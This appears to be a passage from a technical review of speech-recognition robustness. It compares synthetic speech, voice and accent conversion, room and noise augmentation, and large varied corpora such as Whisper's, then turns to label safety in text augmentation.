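A synthesiser also needs transcribed speech to learn a language, so the method would be pointless if it needed as much as a recogniser does. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an existing multilingual synthesiser on 20 to 100 hours of Vietnamese to find out how good it had to be. They had Whisper transcribe both real and synthetic readings of the same sentences, and combined the two error rates into a score:

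$$\text{normalised intelligibility}=\exp\left(\frac{\text{WER}_{\text{real}}-\text{WER}_{\text{synthetic}}}{\text{WER}_{\text{real}}}\right)$$

The score is 1 when Whisper finds the synthetic and real speech equally easy. Training a recogniser on 100 hours of synthetic speech lowered its WER when the score was above about 0.01, and raised it by up to 2 points when the score was lower. The benefit levelled off at about 3 points as the score approached 1. The 0.01 threshold is surprisingly low, because at that score Whisper makes about 5.6 times as many errors on the synthetic speech as on the real speech.

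They then generated 160,000 hours of speech in seven languages, using varied voices and text from many domains. The table gives WERs for a 769-million-parameter Whisper model. The real training speech came from Common Voice, and VoxPopuli consists of European Parliament speeches.

| Further training | Common Voice: French, German, Spanish | Common Voice: Czech, Hungarian | VoxPopuli: French, German, Spanish | VoxPopuli: Czech, Hungarian |
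|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 11.5% | 25.2% | 11.3% | 23.4% |
| 3,800 hours of real speech | 9.0% | 17.6% | 11.0% | 19.9% |
| Real speech and 160,000 hours of synthetic speech | 8.5% | 11.1% | 10.0% | 13.3% |

In French, German and Spanish, the real recordings lowered WER by 2.5 points on Common Voice and 0.3 on VoxPopuli. The synthetic speech then lowered it by another 0.5 points on Common Voice and 1.0 on VoxPopuli. It helped more on VoxPopuli, the unfamiliar source, which is consistent with effective robustness. But the experiment doesn't separate the effects of new text, new voices and much longer training. The gains were much larger in Czech and Hungarian, where Whisper had little original training data, so much of that improvement may simply come from learning the language better.

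In their largest experiment, Wang and colleagues trained on 500,000 hours of synthetic speech in ten languages and reported an average error reduction of 30%. This figure includes the effect of 15,000 hours of real speech, some of it from VoxPopuli. On VoxPopuli's high-resource languages, the real speech alone lowered the error rate from 12.6% to 7.9%, and adding the synthetic speech lowered it only to 7.6%.

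When very little real speech from the target source is available, it may be best to use it to fine-tune the synthesiser. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on three hours of Vietnamese from Common Voice, which lowered WER from 25.4% to 21.6%. Training Whisper on 1,000 hours of synthetic speech before this fine-tuning lowered WER to 20.4%. When they instead used the three hours to fine-tune the synthesiser, and trained Whisper on 1,000 hours of its output, WER fell to 18.6%.

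### Synthetic speech is too clean

Labrak and Sanchez-Cortes's team found that the gap between synthetic and real speech could be partly because synthetic speech sounds too natural. They worked with telephone calls to banks, which are hard to collect because of privacy law, and synthesised new versions of the training calls from their transcripts. A program that predicts listeners' ratings of naturalness gave the real calls 2.08 and the synthetic ones 4.36.

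In Labrak and colleagues' recogniser, a speech encoder converts the call into vectors, a small network translates these into input that a language model accepts, and the language model produces the transcript. Labrak and colleagues compared the internal values that real and synthetic calls produced in each of the language model's 28 layers. They reduced the values to two dimensions and measured the overlap between the two distributions, where 1 means complete overlap. The overlap was 0.23 at layers 3 and 14, and 0.78 at layer 28. The difference was concentrated in the early and middle layers, and little of it remained at the last layer, just before the model outputs words.

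Greater overlap did not reliably mean better recognition. On another measure of separation, speeding up the synthetic speech did the most to mix the two kinds of call in the early layers, but it raised WER from 9.4% to 9.5% in a half-real, half-synthetic training set. Adding room echoes, by convolving the speech with recorded impulse responses, was more useful. It lowered the naturalness rating to 1.34, below that of the real calls, and lowered WER as well:

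| Training speech | Synthetic speech without echoes | Synthetic speech with echoes |
|---|---:|---:|
| All real calls (54 hours), no synthetic speech | 8.68% | 8.68% |
| All real calls and all synthetic calls | 8.74% | 8.01% |
| A quarter of the real calls and all synthetic calls | 9.74% | 9.20% |
| The same, with layer selection | 9.26% | 8.70% |

*Layer selection* lets the recogniser predict words from a weighted mixture of all 28 layers instead of only the last. With layer selection and echoes, 13.6 hours of real calls gave almost the same WER as all 54 hours. Labrak and colleagues conclude that the echoes narrow the gap by reproducing the irregularities of real recordings.

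This is plausible, but they report no run that adds the same echoes to the real calls. Adding reverberation to real speech often helps, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with making synthetic speech more realistic. The method also needs more real data than "25% real" suggests, because the synthetic calls used the transcripts of all 54 hours. A bank would still need those transcripts.

The role of layer selection is even less certain. On real speech, the trained model put 93% of the weight for speech tokens on the last layer, which is close to the ordinary design. Each result comes from a single training run, and two results for what appears to be the same half-and-half mixture are 9.31% and 9.06% with echoes, and 10.08% and 9.38% without them. Differences that large make the half-point improvement from layer selection at 25% real speech hard to trust, especially since layer selection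 made no difference at 50%.

### Rewarding whole transcripts

The training method also affects how much a recogniser can learn from synthetic speech. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to predict each token of the correct transcript, given the correct tokens before it. *When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have* (Kumar, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for whole transcripts it generates.

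Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples four transcripts of each utterance and gives each a reward $r_i$ of one minus its WER. It then compares each reward with the others in the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_4)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\ldots,r_4)}$$

Training makes transcripts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Suppose the four transcripts have WERs of 0%, 20%, 20% and 100%. The rewards are then 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0, and the values of $A_i$ are about 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 and −1.7, so the largest weight goes to making the worst transcript less likely.

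Kumar and colleagues started from a recogniser trained on audiobooks, which had a WER of 66.4% on the bank calls. Supervised fine-tuning on 54 hours of synthetic calls, with echoes, lowered this to 36.7%. GRPO alone on the same calls gave 22.1%, and supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO gave 20.2%. Supervised fine-tuning on the real calls gave 10.3%, about half the WER of the best method using synthetic speech.

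Most of the improvement came from fewer inserted words. After supervised fine-tuning on synthetic speech, the recogniser often kept writing fluent text after the caller had stopped talking. Insertions contributed 24.8 points of its WER, compared with 8.4 with GRPO. Kumar and colleagues suggest that supervised training forces the model to account for every glitch in the synthetic audio, which teaches it to write words without clear evidence in the sound. Under GRPO, a long string of invented words gets a very low reward.

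Adding 5 hours of real calls to the 54 hours of synthetic speech lowered the WER under GRPO from 22.1% to 15.5%, and adding all 54 real hours lowered it to 12.6%. But GRPO on the real calls alone gave 10.8%, so the synthetic speech made results worse when there was plenty of real speech. With only one hour of real calls, increasing the synthetic speech from 25 to 54 hours raised the WER from 16.8% to 20.3%.

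Labrak and colleagues, by contrast, improved on a baseline trained only on real speech by adding an equal amount of synthetic speech with echoes. They used supervised training, a larger language model and a recogniser already trained on 38 hours of calls, and any of these could explain the difference. A ratio of synthetic to real speech that works in one setup may not work in another, even for the same bank calls.

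### Converting voices and accents

Bagat, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Audio Generation Framework for Air Traffic Control Speech Recognition*, compared text-to-speech, voice conversion and accent conversion on the same task. Air-traffic radio is noisy and full of set phrases, and many of the speakers are not native English speakers. They fine-tuned the 244-million-parameter Whisper model on synthetic speech, either alone or with 72 minutes of real radio speech. "Radio" in the table means they also imitated the radio channel by cutting the bandwidth and adding noise extracted from the real recordings.

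| Synthetic training speech | Synthetic only | Real and synthetic |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 63.3% | 22.7% |
| Text-to-speech | 53.9% | 22.9% |
| Text-to-speech, radio | 33.8% | 21.7% |
| Voice conversion, radio | 24.2% | 22.5% |
| Conversion to a native accent, radio | 41.6% | 25.9% |
| Conversion to non-native accents and new voices | 38.2% | 21.6% |
| Conversion to non-native accents and new voices, radio | 31.5% | 22.0% |

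Training on voice-converted speech alone worked nearly as well as training on real speech, probably because conversion keeps the accents and timing of real controllers and pilots. That would also explain why adding converted speech to the real recordings helped little.

Bagat and colleagues conclude that a recogniser for air-traffic radio needs a variety of accents more than a variety of speakers. Their text-to-speech results don't fit this well. A synthesiser trained on native speakers produced native-sounding speech, yet adding that speech to real speech, with the radio channel applied, helped almost as much as adding the best accent-converted speech. Conversion to a native accent made results worse, but the accent is unlikely to be the whole reason, since native-sounding synthetic speech helped. Faults in the converted audio may have contributed.

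In *Synthetic Cross-accent Data Augmentation for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Klumpp, Chitkara and colleagues (2023) test more clearly whether training on an imitated accent improves recognition of the real one. They converted American audiobook recordings to seven other accents, with 53 hours in each, and trained a recogniser from scratch on 80% real American speech and 20% converted speech. The table gives WERs on real speech.

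| Accent of the added speech | American | Arabic | Hindi | Mandarin | European |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None added | 10.2% | 24.7% | 23.5% | 33.9% | 37.9% |
| Arabic | 10.4% | 23.4% | 23.3% | 33.5% | 38.4% |
| Hindi | 10.3% | 24.7% | 22.0% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
| Mandarin | 10.5% | 24.9% | 23.5% | 32.7% | 38.9% |
| All seven | 9.7% | 23.4% | 22.4% | 32.2% | 37.6% |

Training on converted speech in each accent lowered WER mainly on that accent, by 1.2 to 1.5 points, and slightly raised it on American speech. General regularisation would not produce this pattern. The converter had learned its accents from L2-Arctic, which also supplied the Arabic, Hindi and Mandarin tests, so some of the gain may be specific to that collection's few speakers.

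Adding all seven accents lowered WER by a relative 5% or so on American speech and on each of the three test accents, which looks more like a general improvement. It barely lowered WER on the European accents, which the converter had not imitated. A version pretrained on American speech with HuBERT mostly got worse. Adding all seven accents raised its WER from 26.9% to 29.4% on the Arabic accent and from 34.2% to 37.3% on the Mandarin accent. Klumpp and colleagues suggest that such a model needs accented speech in its pretraining data.

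Cloning the voices of people who already have the accent requires no converter. Nespoli, Barreda and Naylor (2024), in *Zero Shot Text to Speech Augmentation for Automatic Speech Recognition*, report that training on such cloned speech lowered WER on accented speech by up to 5% in relative terms. Training on a mix of the synthetic speech and a modest amount of real accented speech gave up to 14% fewer errors than training on real accented speech alone.

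### Accent-specific edits and random ones

*Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning* (Halychanskyi, Bozdag and colleagues, 2026) compared imitated Indian and Korean accents in English with meaningless changes to pronunciation, which none of the experiments above did. Its synthesiser takes a sequence of phonemes (the sounds that distinguish one word from another), along with the length, pitch and loudness of each. The researchers first adapted it to one speaker of the target accent using ten utterances, about 36 seconds of speech. They then took American readings of other sentences and had a large language model rewrite the phonemes to match the accent. For Indian English, it might change the first sound of "will" to a "v".

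For comparison, they replaced the same share of phonemes at random (19% for Indian English and 35% for Korean English). They also tried the phonemes that real Indian speakers had used, with and without those speakers' timing and intonation. They fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on up to 500 synthetic utterances of each kind, repeated each experiment seven times, and tested on real speech from three speakers per accent.

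The random edits produced speech that Whisper recognized poorly, with a WER of 47.2% on the Indian version and 93.4% on the Korean one, compared with 14.8% and 33.8% for the language model's edits. But as training data, the random edits did almost as well as the accent-specific ones for Indian English and only modestly worse for Korean English. Even the phonemes of real Indian speakers usually beat random ones by less than a point. Adding those speakers' timing and intonation increased the advantage to about 2 points with the largest training set.

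Halychanskyi and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit comes from general robustness to varied pronunciation. This would weaken the premise that augmentation must resemble the shift it targets, since random phonemes resemble an Indian accent only in that words sound different from their American pronunciation. Random phonemes also meet the requirement of label preservation only loosely, because the transcript often no longer matches what Whisper could recognize in the audio.

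However, their results for each speaker suggest another explanation. The table averages them over the three speakers of each accent.

| Fine-tuning speech | Indian English | Korean English |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 25.6% | 23.4% |
| 500 synthetic utterances, adapted voice, no phoneme edits | 17.5% | 17.7% |
| 500 synthetic utterances, adapted voice, accent-specific edits | 16.9% | 15.8% |
| Real accented speech | 11.4% | 12.7% |

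Adapting the synthesiser to a real speaker, without editing any phonemes, gave 93% of the improvement for Indian English and 75% for Korean English. The random edits used the same adapted voice, so their audio still resembled the target accent. Most of that resemblance came from the adaptation, according to an automatic measure of accent similarity. The source sentences also matched those in the test collection. The comparison therefore shows that accurate phoneme edits add little, but not that resemblance to the shift is unimportant.

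Halychanskyi and colleagues also turned off SpecAugment. Random phonemes may have supplied the regularisation that SpecAugment's masking would normally provide, so they might help less in an ordinary training setup. Klumpp's results suggest that resemblance to the target accent matters to some extent, because random changes would not have helped with Arabic, Hindi and Mandarin accents one at a time. In both experiments, the benefit of imitating the right pronunciation was only a point or two.

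The experiment also tested adding synthetic speech to real speech, which helped only when there were few real utterances. With three real Indian English utterances, adding 500 synthetic ones lowered WER from 19.5% to 16.8%. It also made the result depend much less on which three utterances were used, reducing the standard deviation between runs from 3.1 points to 0.5. With about eight or more real utterances, training on the real speech alone was better. For Korean English, adding synthetic speech to five real utterances lowered WER from 20.4% to 15.8%, and it continued to help until there were about 25 real utterances.

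Halychanskyi and colleagues explain that a fixed set of 500 synthetic utterances dilutes the real ones. Eight real utterances are only 1.6% of such a mixture, and giving them more weight might have moved the crossover. But building the synthesiser had already taken ten real utterances, so a team with ten recordings of Indian English could fine-tune the recogniser on them directly and, going by these results, probably do better. Three utterances were enough for the synthesiser to come close to its best scores for accent and naturalness, but those scores don't measure how useful its speech is for training.

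### Synthetic test sets

Engineers who lack real speech for training may also lack it for testing, and synthetic test sets can mislead them badly. Goodarzi and Wabnik's team cloned the voices of 80 children from ENNI, a collection of stories that children aged 7 to 12 told from pictures. They fine-tuned Whisper on 16,000 synthetic utterances and tested it on both synthetic and real children's speech.

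| Fine-tuning speech | WER on synthetic children | WER on real children |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 7.7% | 19.8% |
| Real | 4.4% | 8.8% |
| Synthetic | 2.1% | 16.4% |
| Real and synthetic | 1.9% | 9.2% |

The recogniser had a WER of 2.1% on the synthetic test but got about one word in six wrong with real children, so a team with only the synthetic test might think the problem solved. The synthetic test also ranks the recognisers wrongly. Training on synthetic speech gave much better results on that test than training on real speech, but about twice as many errors on real children.

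Matching the text to the test data mattered more than matching the voices. Fine-tuning on synthetic speech with ENNI sentences in the voices of children from another collection, MyST, gave a WER of 17.7% on real ENNI speech. Using MyST sentences in ENNI voices gave 24.5%, which was worse than no fine-tuning. Goodarzi and colleagues had also removed "um", "uh" and other hesitations from the text before synthesis, which may be one reason the synthetic speech was so easy to understand.

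Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Twins*, measure how misleading a synthetic test set is by the number of randomly chosen real recordings that would estimate a recogniser's true WER equally well. They made synthetic copies of 507 Turkish recordings from Common Voice and tested six recognisers. Speech in the stock voices of XTTS, a widely used synthesiser, estimated WER only as well as about nine real recordings. Imitating the channel of each original raised this to 45. The best combination used a second synthesiser, Chatterbox, to clone each speaker and then imitated the channel, which raised the number to 122 (95% confidence interval 49 to 239). With 19 recognisers, the number for this combination was 70.

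Cloning mainly helped identify which sentences were hard to recognise. With Chatterbox, it raised the correlation between real and synthetic sentence difficulty from 0.41 to 0.55. Imitating the channel instead changed the overall error rate, which helped only when the synthetic speech was too easy. A third synthesiser, VoxCPM2, had the highest correlation, 0.62, but its cloned speech was so easy to recognise that WER was 10.2 points too low. As a result, the whole test set was only as useful as three real recordings.

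The six recognisers ranked in the same order on the Chatterbox copies as on the real recordings, so a synthetic test can still support rough comparisons between existing systems. The children's results show why such comparisons are unsafe when one of the recognisers has trained on speech from the synthesiser that made the test. Tuncer and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of real recordings to choose the synthesiser and to report how closely its test results match real ones.

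## Large and varied speech corpora compared with augmentation

A team can collect more varied recordings instead of altering the ones it already has. The survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) attributes the robustness of OpenAI's Whisper to the scale and diversity of its training audio. It suggests that scale and diversity can substitute for carefully curated data and complicated training methods. On this view, robustness to natural shift comes mainly from the breadth of real training speech, and augmentation adds little.

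The claim that varied speech corpora provide robustness that augmentation cannot depends on three conditions. First, broad training data must help more on unfamiliar sources than on familiar ones, because otherwise the recogniser is only better in general. Second, the gain must come from the variety of the speech rather than from the size of the corpus or network, although broad collections are usually large and usually used with large networks. Third, augmentation must be unable to create the same variety from a narrow collection.

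### Combining sources

Narayanan, Misra and colleagues (2018), in *Toward domain-invariant speech recognition via large scale training*, pooled 162,000 hours of English speech from Google's search, dictation, home loudspeaker, call-centre and YouTube data. They tested on telephone conversations, a source missing from all the training sets in the table. In every experiment, they reduced the bandwidth of a random half of the training audio to that of a telephone, so even the rows without noise or codecs include some augmentation.

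| Training data | Dictation | Dictation with simulated noise | Telephone conversations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Search and dictation (35,000 hours) | 7.7% | 30.6% | 31.4% |
| Search and dictation, with simulated noise | 7.8% | 12.3% | – |
| Call centre (1,000 hours) | 97.8% | – | 27.8% |
| YouTube (117,000 hours) | 13.9% | – | 24.2% |
| All sources (162,000 hours) | 7.6% | 24.5% | 20.9% |
| All sources, with simulated noise | 8.4% | 15.5% | 22.3% |
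| All sources, with simulated codecs | 7.8% | 24.3% | 22.8% |

The recogniser trained on all sources was no better at dictation than the one trained on search and dictation, but its WER on telephone conversations was 10.5 points lower. Dictation is in-distribution for both, so nearly all of the gain on telephone conversations is effective robustness.

The amount of data can't fully explain the benefit of pooling. The call-centre recogniser, trained on only 1,000 hours of speech, beat the search and dictation recogniser on telephone conversations. (It failed on dictation because its training audio had no frequencies above 4,000 hertz.) Call-centre speech is the closest of Google's sources to the telephone test, so some of the benefit probably came from including speech similar to the test speech.

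Adding simulated noise to the original sources lowered WER on noisy dictation from 30.6% to 12.3%, while adding the other sources lowered it only to 24.5%. But when Narayanan and colleagues added noise or applied codecs to the pooled data, WER on telephone conversations went up. The codecs were MP3 and AAC, which are usually used for music and video soundtracks, so their effects may not have resembled those of a phone line. Adding noise also helped less with the pooled data than with search and dictation alone. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the noisy and clean versions of each source made up too little of the mixture, and that learning to ignore so many differences at once is harder. A larger network might have performed better.

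A small amount of real telephone speech helped more than any of the above. Fine-tuning the pooled recogniser on 10 hours of it lowered WER from 20.9% to 13.2%, slightly better than training from scratch on 700 hours (13.5%). The search and dictation recogniser reached 16.3% after fine-tuning on the same 10 hours.

Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR*, separated the effect of broader training data from that of augmentation more cleanly. They trained the same 270-million-parameter design on each of five public collections and then on all five together, always with SpecAugment. They then trained the recogniser built on all five further, with added noise and room echoes. Except in the last row, neither of the two tests below came from a training collection. For the CHiME-6 dinner parties, software first isolated each speaker using 12 microphone channels.

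| Training data | Hours | Noisy social media videos | CHiME-6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Common Voice | 693 | 70.5% | 77.9% |
| LibriSpeech | 960 | 37.6% | 79.6% |
| TED-LIUM talks | 452 | 32.0% | 70.5% |
| Telephone conversations | 2,300 | 33.8% | 67.0% |
| All five collections | 4,500 | 22.4% | 56.9% |
| All five, with noise and echoes | 4,500 | 21.5% | 51.7% |
| Social media videos | 5,000 | 19.1% | – |

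On the videos, combining the collections lowered WER by 9.6 points compared with the best single collection, and augmentation lowered it by another 0.9. On the dinner parties, combining the collections lowered WER by 10.1 points and augmentation by another 5.2. Augmentation helped more there, probably because distant microphones and household noise resemble the conditions it simulated. Likhomanenko and colleagues report no run that continued training without noise, so some of augmentation's benefit may come from the additional training.

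Again, more hours didn't guarantee better results. The TED talks were the best single source for the videos, although the telephone collection was five times as large. Common Voice did badly even though thousands of volunteers recorded it on their own equipment. Its sentences may have been too uniform in length, averaging 5.7 seconds with little variation. The recogniser trained on them had a WER of 47.0% on TED test segments averaging 8 seconds and 68.5% on validation segments averaging 11.

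The advantage of augmentation disappeared once the recognisers were fine-tuned on ten hours of transcribed video. After fine-tuning on ten minutes of video, WER on the noisy videos was 21.6% without augmentation and 20.8% with it. After an hour, the figures were 19.2% and 18.8%, close to the 19.1% of the recogniser trained on 5,000 hours of video. After ten hours, they were 17.8% and 17.9%.

### Pretraining on untranscribed speech

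Transcripts are expensive, but untranscribed speech is plentiful. Wav2vec 2.0 learns from it by hiding parts of a recording and distinguishing the true content of each gap from 100 wrong alternatives. Engineers then fine-tune the network on transcribed speech. In *Robust wav2vec 2.0*, Hsu, Sriram and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when the untranscribed, transcribed and test speech come from different sources.

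After fine-tuning on 10 hours of audiobooks, networks pretrained only on audiobooks had a WER of 18.5% on European Parliament speeches, which were absent from all training. Adding TED talks to the pretraining lowered it to 14.4%, but then adding telephone calls raised it to 15.4%. When networks were instead fine-tuned on telephone calls and tested on Common Voice, a third pretraining source did help, lowering WER from at least 34.1% with any two sources to 30.9% with all three.

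Each added source also brought more hours, so Hsu and colleagues ran another experiment that fixed pretraining speech at 450 hours. They fine-tuned on transcribed TED talks and tested on audiobooks. WER was 23.1% when all the pretraining speech came from TED, 16.0% when a quarter of it came from audiobooks, and 14.2% when three quarters did. With only audiobooks, it rose to 15.7%. The composition of the data therefore matters a great deal at a fixed size, and the best mixture included both the fine-tuning source and the test source.

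In the largest experiment, pretraining on more than 60,000 hours of audiobooks, telephone calls and Common Voice closed 66% to 73% of the gap between recognisers fine-tuned on transcripts from a different source than the test audio and those fine-tuned on transcripts from the same source. With pretraining, WER on CallHome was 14.6% after fine-tuning on audiobook transcripts and 9.9% after fine-tuning on telephone transcripts. Without pretraining, the figures were 26.4% and 10.3%, though these come from an earlier study that reduced its test audio to telephone bandwidth.

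Since the pretraining data included telephone calls, CallHome doesn't test performance on a channel absent from training. TED talks are a better test because they were in neither the pretraining nor the fine-tuning data. On these talks, the recogniser fine-tuned on audiobooks had a WER of 5.4%, compared with 9.4% without pretraining. All these tests used language models built from text in the target domain, so they measure robustness to unfamiliar sound much more than to unfamiliar vocabulary.

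### Whisper

Radford's team trained Whisper on a much broader set of recordings, using transcripts from the internet. The 680,000 hours of audio cover many speakers, rooms and microphones, and include 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English. The team removed transcripts that looked machine-made so that Whisper wouldn't learn another recogniser's mistakes.

Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with the wav2vec 2.0 recogniser that matches it on LibriSpeech, and found that Whisper made 55% fewer errors on average on other English test sets. The reduction was 70% on Common Voice, 61% on the CHiME-6 dinner parties, 54% on the African American interviews and 46% on AMI's distant microphone. Whisper still had a WER of 36.4% on that microphone, compared with 16.9% on headset recordings of the same meetings.

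The training data may not explain all of this difference. Radford and colleagues used no augmentation for the original Whisper models and say that they relied on the diversity of the training set. But the model in this comparison is Large V2, which they trained for 2.5 times as many passes as the original models, with SpecAugment and two other regularisers. SpecAugment's masking is unlikely to explain much of the difference, because Likhomanenko and colleagues also used it for their LibriSpeech recogniser, which transferred poorly to other sources.

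The smallest Whisper model gives better evidence about masking and network size. It had 39 million parameters and was trained without augmentation. Its WER on LibriSpeech was a mediocre 6.7%, but it roughly matched the best LibriSpeech-trained recogniser on the other test sets. So a model can have a lot of effective robustness without masking or a huge network, although Whisper was also trained on far more transcribed speech than the models it was compared with.

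Radford and colleagues separated amount from breadth by training medium-sized models on random samples of the data, which keep roughly the same mixture of sources:

| Training speech, all languages | Average WER on 12 English test sets |
|---:|---:|
| 3,405 hours | 30.5% |
| 6,811 hours | 19.6% |
| 13,621 hours | 14.4% |
| 27,243 hours | 12.3% |
| 54,486 hours | 10.9% |
| 681,070 hours | 9.9% |

The amount of speech matters a lot at first, but the last twelvefold increase lowered English WER by only one point. A much smaller collection with Whisper's variety would have given most of the benefit for English. In other languages, which had less speech to begin with, average WER fell from 36.4% to 29.2% over the same increase. Radford and colleagues say the slowdown could also mean that the models needed to be larger or to train for longer.

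Network size does affect robustness when the training data stays the same. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) tested recognisers on real accented speech, dinner parties and meetings, along with many synthetic shifts. Its score is the increase in WER over clean speech, divided by an estimate of how badly each condition degrades the sound. Whisper's base and medium models were trained on the same data without augmentation, but the medium model has about ten times as many parameters. Its score was 12.4 on accents, compared with 30.1 for the base model, and 41.8 on distant microphones, compared with 63.9. The difference in WER on clean speech was smaller, at 7.9% for the medium model and 9.6% for the base model.

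Across all the recognisers, Shah and colleagues found that robustness improved with network size but hardly at all with hours of training speech, which they see as somewhat at odds with the usual belief in the value of large data sets. But hours are a poor measure of variety. The large wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT networks were pretrained on 60,000 hours of speech, nearly all of it from audiobooks, and were among the least robust to accents and distant microphones, as the breadth explanation predicts.

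### Augmenting a small collection instead

Few teams can collect the 680,000 hours of speech used to train Whisper, so Liu and colleagues tried to create some of its variety artificially. Their random changes to pitch, loudness and vowels did no better on accents than other augmentations, but the more important comparison is with Whisper's base model, which has the same architecture as theirs. In the table, "altered" refers to the model trained with these changes, for three times as long as the unaltered model.

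| Training data | LibriSpeech test-other | Non-native adults | Schoolchildren | Younger children |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LibriSpeech, 960 hours | 29.0% | 56.6% | 77.3% | 90.4% |
| LibriSpeech, altered | 21.8% | 40.3% | 58.0% | 82.7% |
| Whisper, 680,000 hours | 13.0% | 22.0% | 31.7% | 50.9% |

The altered version closed 42% of the gap to Whisper on the schoolchildren's speech, 47% on non-native speech and 20% on the younger children's speech. Part of these gains came from longer training. WER also fell by 42% on LibriSpeech's clean test recordings, a larger relative drop in WER than on any of the unfamiliar sets, so there is little sign of effective robustness.

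Liu and colleagues also tried varying only the text, training on synthetic speech in which a single voice read Wikipedia-based conversations. WER was close to zero on more synthetic speech of the same kind but above 100% on real recordings. With 54 voices and random changes to speed, pitch and loudness, WER on LibriSpeech briefly fell to between 70% and 80%, then rose above 100% again with further training.

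They conclude that robustness depends mainly on acoustic variety. The experiment shows that varied text can't make up for a single synthetic voice, but it gives little evidence of how much varied text would add to real recordings. Synthetic speech helped Wang's team far more, but they started from a Whisper model that had already been trained on real speech.

### Where recognisers still fail

Training on large speech collections hasn't removed the accuracy gaps between accents. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), a study for the voice software company Hume AI, tested about 40 recognisers. The ten best had WERs of 4.4% to 7.0% on native English speakers and 6.6% to 13.0% on people from places such as India, Nigeria and the Philippines, where English is widely used as a second language. The accent test contains only about an hour of speech, so small differences between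 recognisers mean little.

Larger collections support the same conclusion. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) covers 14 English accents in 129 hours of role-played calls, and reports large gaps between the best and worst accents even for recognisers with low average WER. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) reports substantial gaps between standard English and six other varieties, including Scottish and Singaporean English. In Shah's tests, Nvidia's Canary had the lowest WER of any recogniser on clean Spanish, at 3.2%, but its WER on accented Spanish was 205 points higher.

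Distant speech is even harder to recognise when there is noise. In *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026), 15 people, 13 of them non-native speakers, read sentences in an echo-free chamber, and a simulator reproduced how their voices would sound in 14 furnished rooms. The table shows results for 15 leading recognisers.

| Condition | Average WER | Best | Worst |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Close microphone | 4.4% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
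| Room, SNR of 14 dB or more | 10.1% | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| Room, SNR of 8 to 12 dB | 20.5% | 13.9% | 29.5% |
| Room, SNR of −2 to 6 dB | 41.3% | 28.4% | 57.0% |

The recognisers were within 1.6 points of one another on close speech but almost 29 points apart in the noisiest rooms, so a score on clean speech is a poor guide to performance at a distance. The choice of test set also mattered for Likhomanenko and colleagues, who found that WER on TED talks explained 90% of the variation in WER on their videos, while WER on Common Voice explained only 20%.

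Treble Technologies, which led the benchmark, sells acoustic simulation software, so its check against a real room matters. Average WER was 29.0% with impulse responses measured in an office and 27.7% with simulated ones. The small difference supports the room simulation, but both versions use the same calm readings from the chamber, so neither includes the changes people make to their speech when they talk over noise.

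Background speech is among the kinds of noise that most impair speech recognition. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) tested recognition of requests to financial voice assistants by speakers with British accents. Average WER was 6.0% on clean speech, 9.8% with reverberation, 12.9% over a telephone channel, 20.0% with overlapping talk and 28.6% when these difficulties were combined. Ayllon and colleagues also found that the ten best recognisers had WERs of 2.6% to 4.0% with background music but 12.5% to 19.5% with noise such as traffic and crowd chatter.

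Public test sets may make recognisers look better than they are. Ayllon and colleagues silenced names and numbers in public test recordings and checked whether recognisers still wrote the missing words. They also checked whether recognisers repeated known errors in the official transcripts. Most of the 11 recognisers showed signs of tuning to a public benchmark on at least one of the study's four tests. Some of the apparent robustness of recent recognisers on familiar benchmarks may therefore come from memorising the test data, rather than from broader training data or augmentation.

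## When altering a text changes its label

Augmentation is more likely to make a label wrong in text than in speech, because a text's label describes what the words mean and text augmentation changes the words. An alteration is label-preserving if a careful reader would give the altered text the same label as the original. Pluščec and Šnajder (2023), in *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP*, call the probability that a method preserves the label its *safety*. *Data Augmentation in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that many researchers accept a looser rule, under which an alteration may change the correct label as long as the recorded label changes with it.

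### Why small edits aren't safe

An engineer can add noise too faint to change the label of a recording or an image. Text is discrete, so edits have a minimum size, and even the smallest can reverse the meaning. For example, "I would now recommend it" and "I would not recommend it" differ by one letter. But a large edit can leave the label unchanged, as when a favourable film review loses its plot summary.

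In sentiment classification, the label often depends on one short word. *EDA* (Wei and Zou, 2019) describes a popular set of word edits, which are synonym replacement, insertion, swapping and deletion. Each altered copy of a sentence gets one of these four edits, chosen at random. For large training sets, *EDA* recommends making four copies of each sentence and, when deletion is chosen, removing each word with a probability of 10%. The "not" in "The ending is not good" therefore has a 2.5% chance of being deleted in each copy, and an almost 10% chance of being deleted in at least one of the four. For a training set of 500 sentences, *EDA* recommends 16 copies and a deletion rate of 5%, which raises the chance of losing "not" in at least one copy to 18%.

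Replacing a word with a synonym can change the label in textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, give an example in which the premise mentions an elderly woman in a crowd and the hypothesis says that the crowd contains an elderly woman. If "woman" becomes "person" in the premise, the hypothesis no longer follows. Making the same replacement only in the hypothesis would keep the label, because a crowd with an elderly woman in it also contains an elderly person. A list of safe synonyms can't account for this, because whether a replacement is safe depends on which sentence it is in.

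Toxicity depends on who is speaking and to whom. "Queer" was long an insult, and many gay people now use it for themselves. "We queers look after each other" is friendly, but changing "we" to "you" could easily make it a sneer. A synonym tool might also replace "queers" with a slur that nobody has reclaimed.

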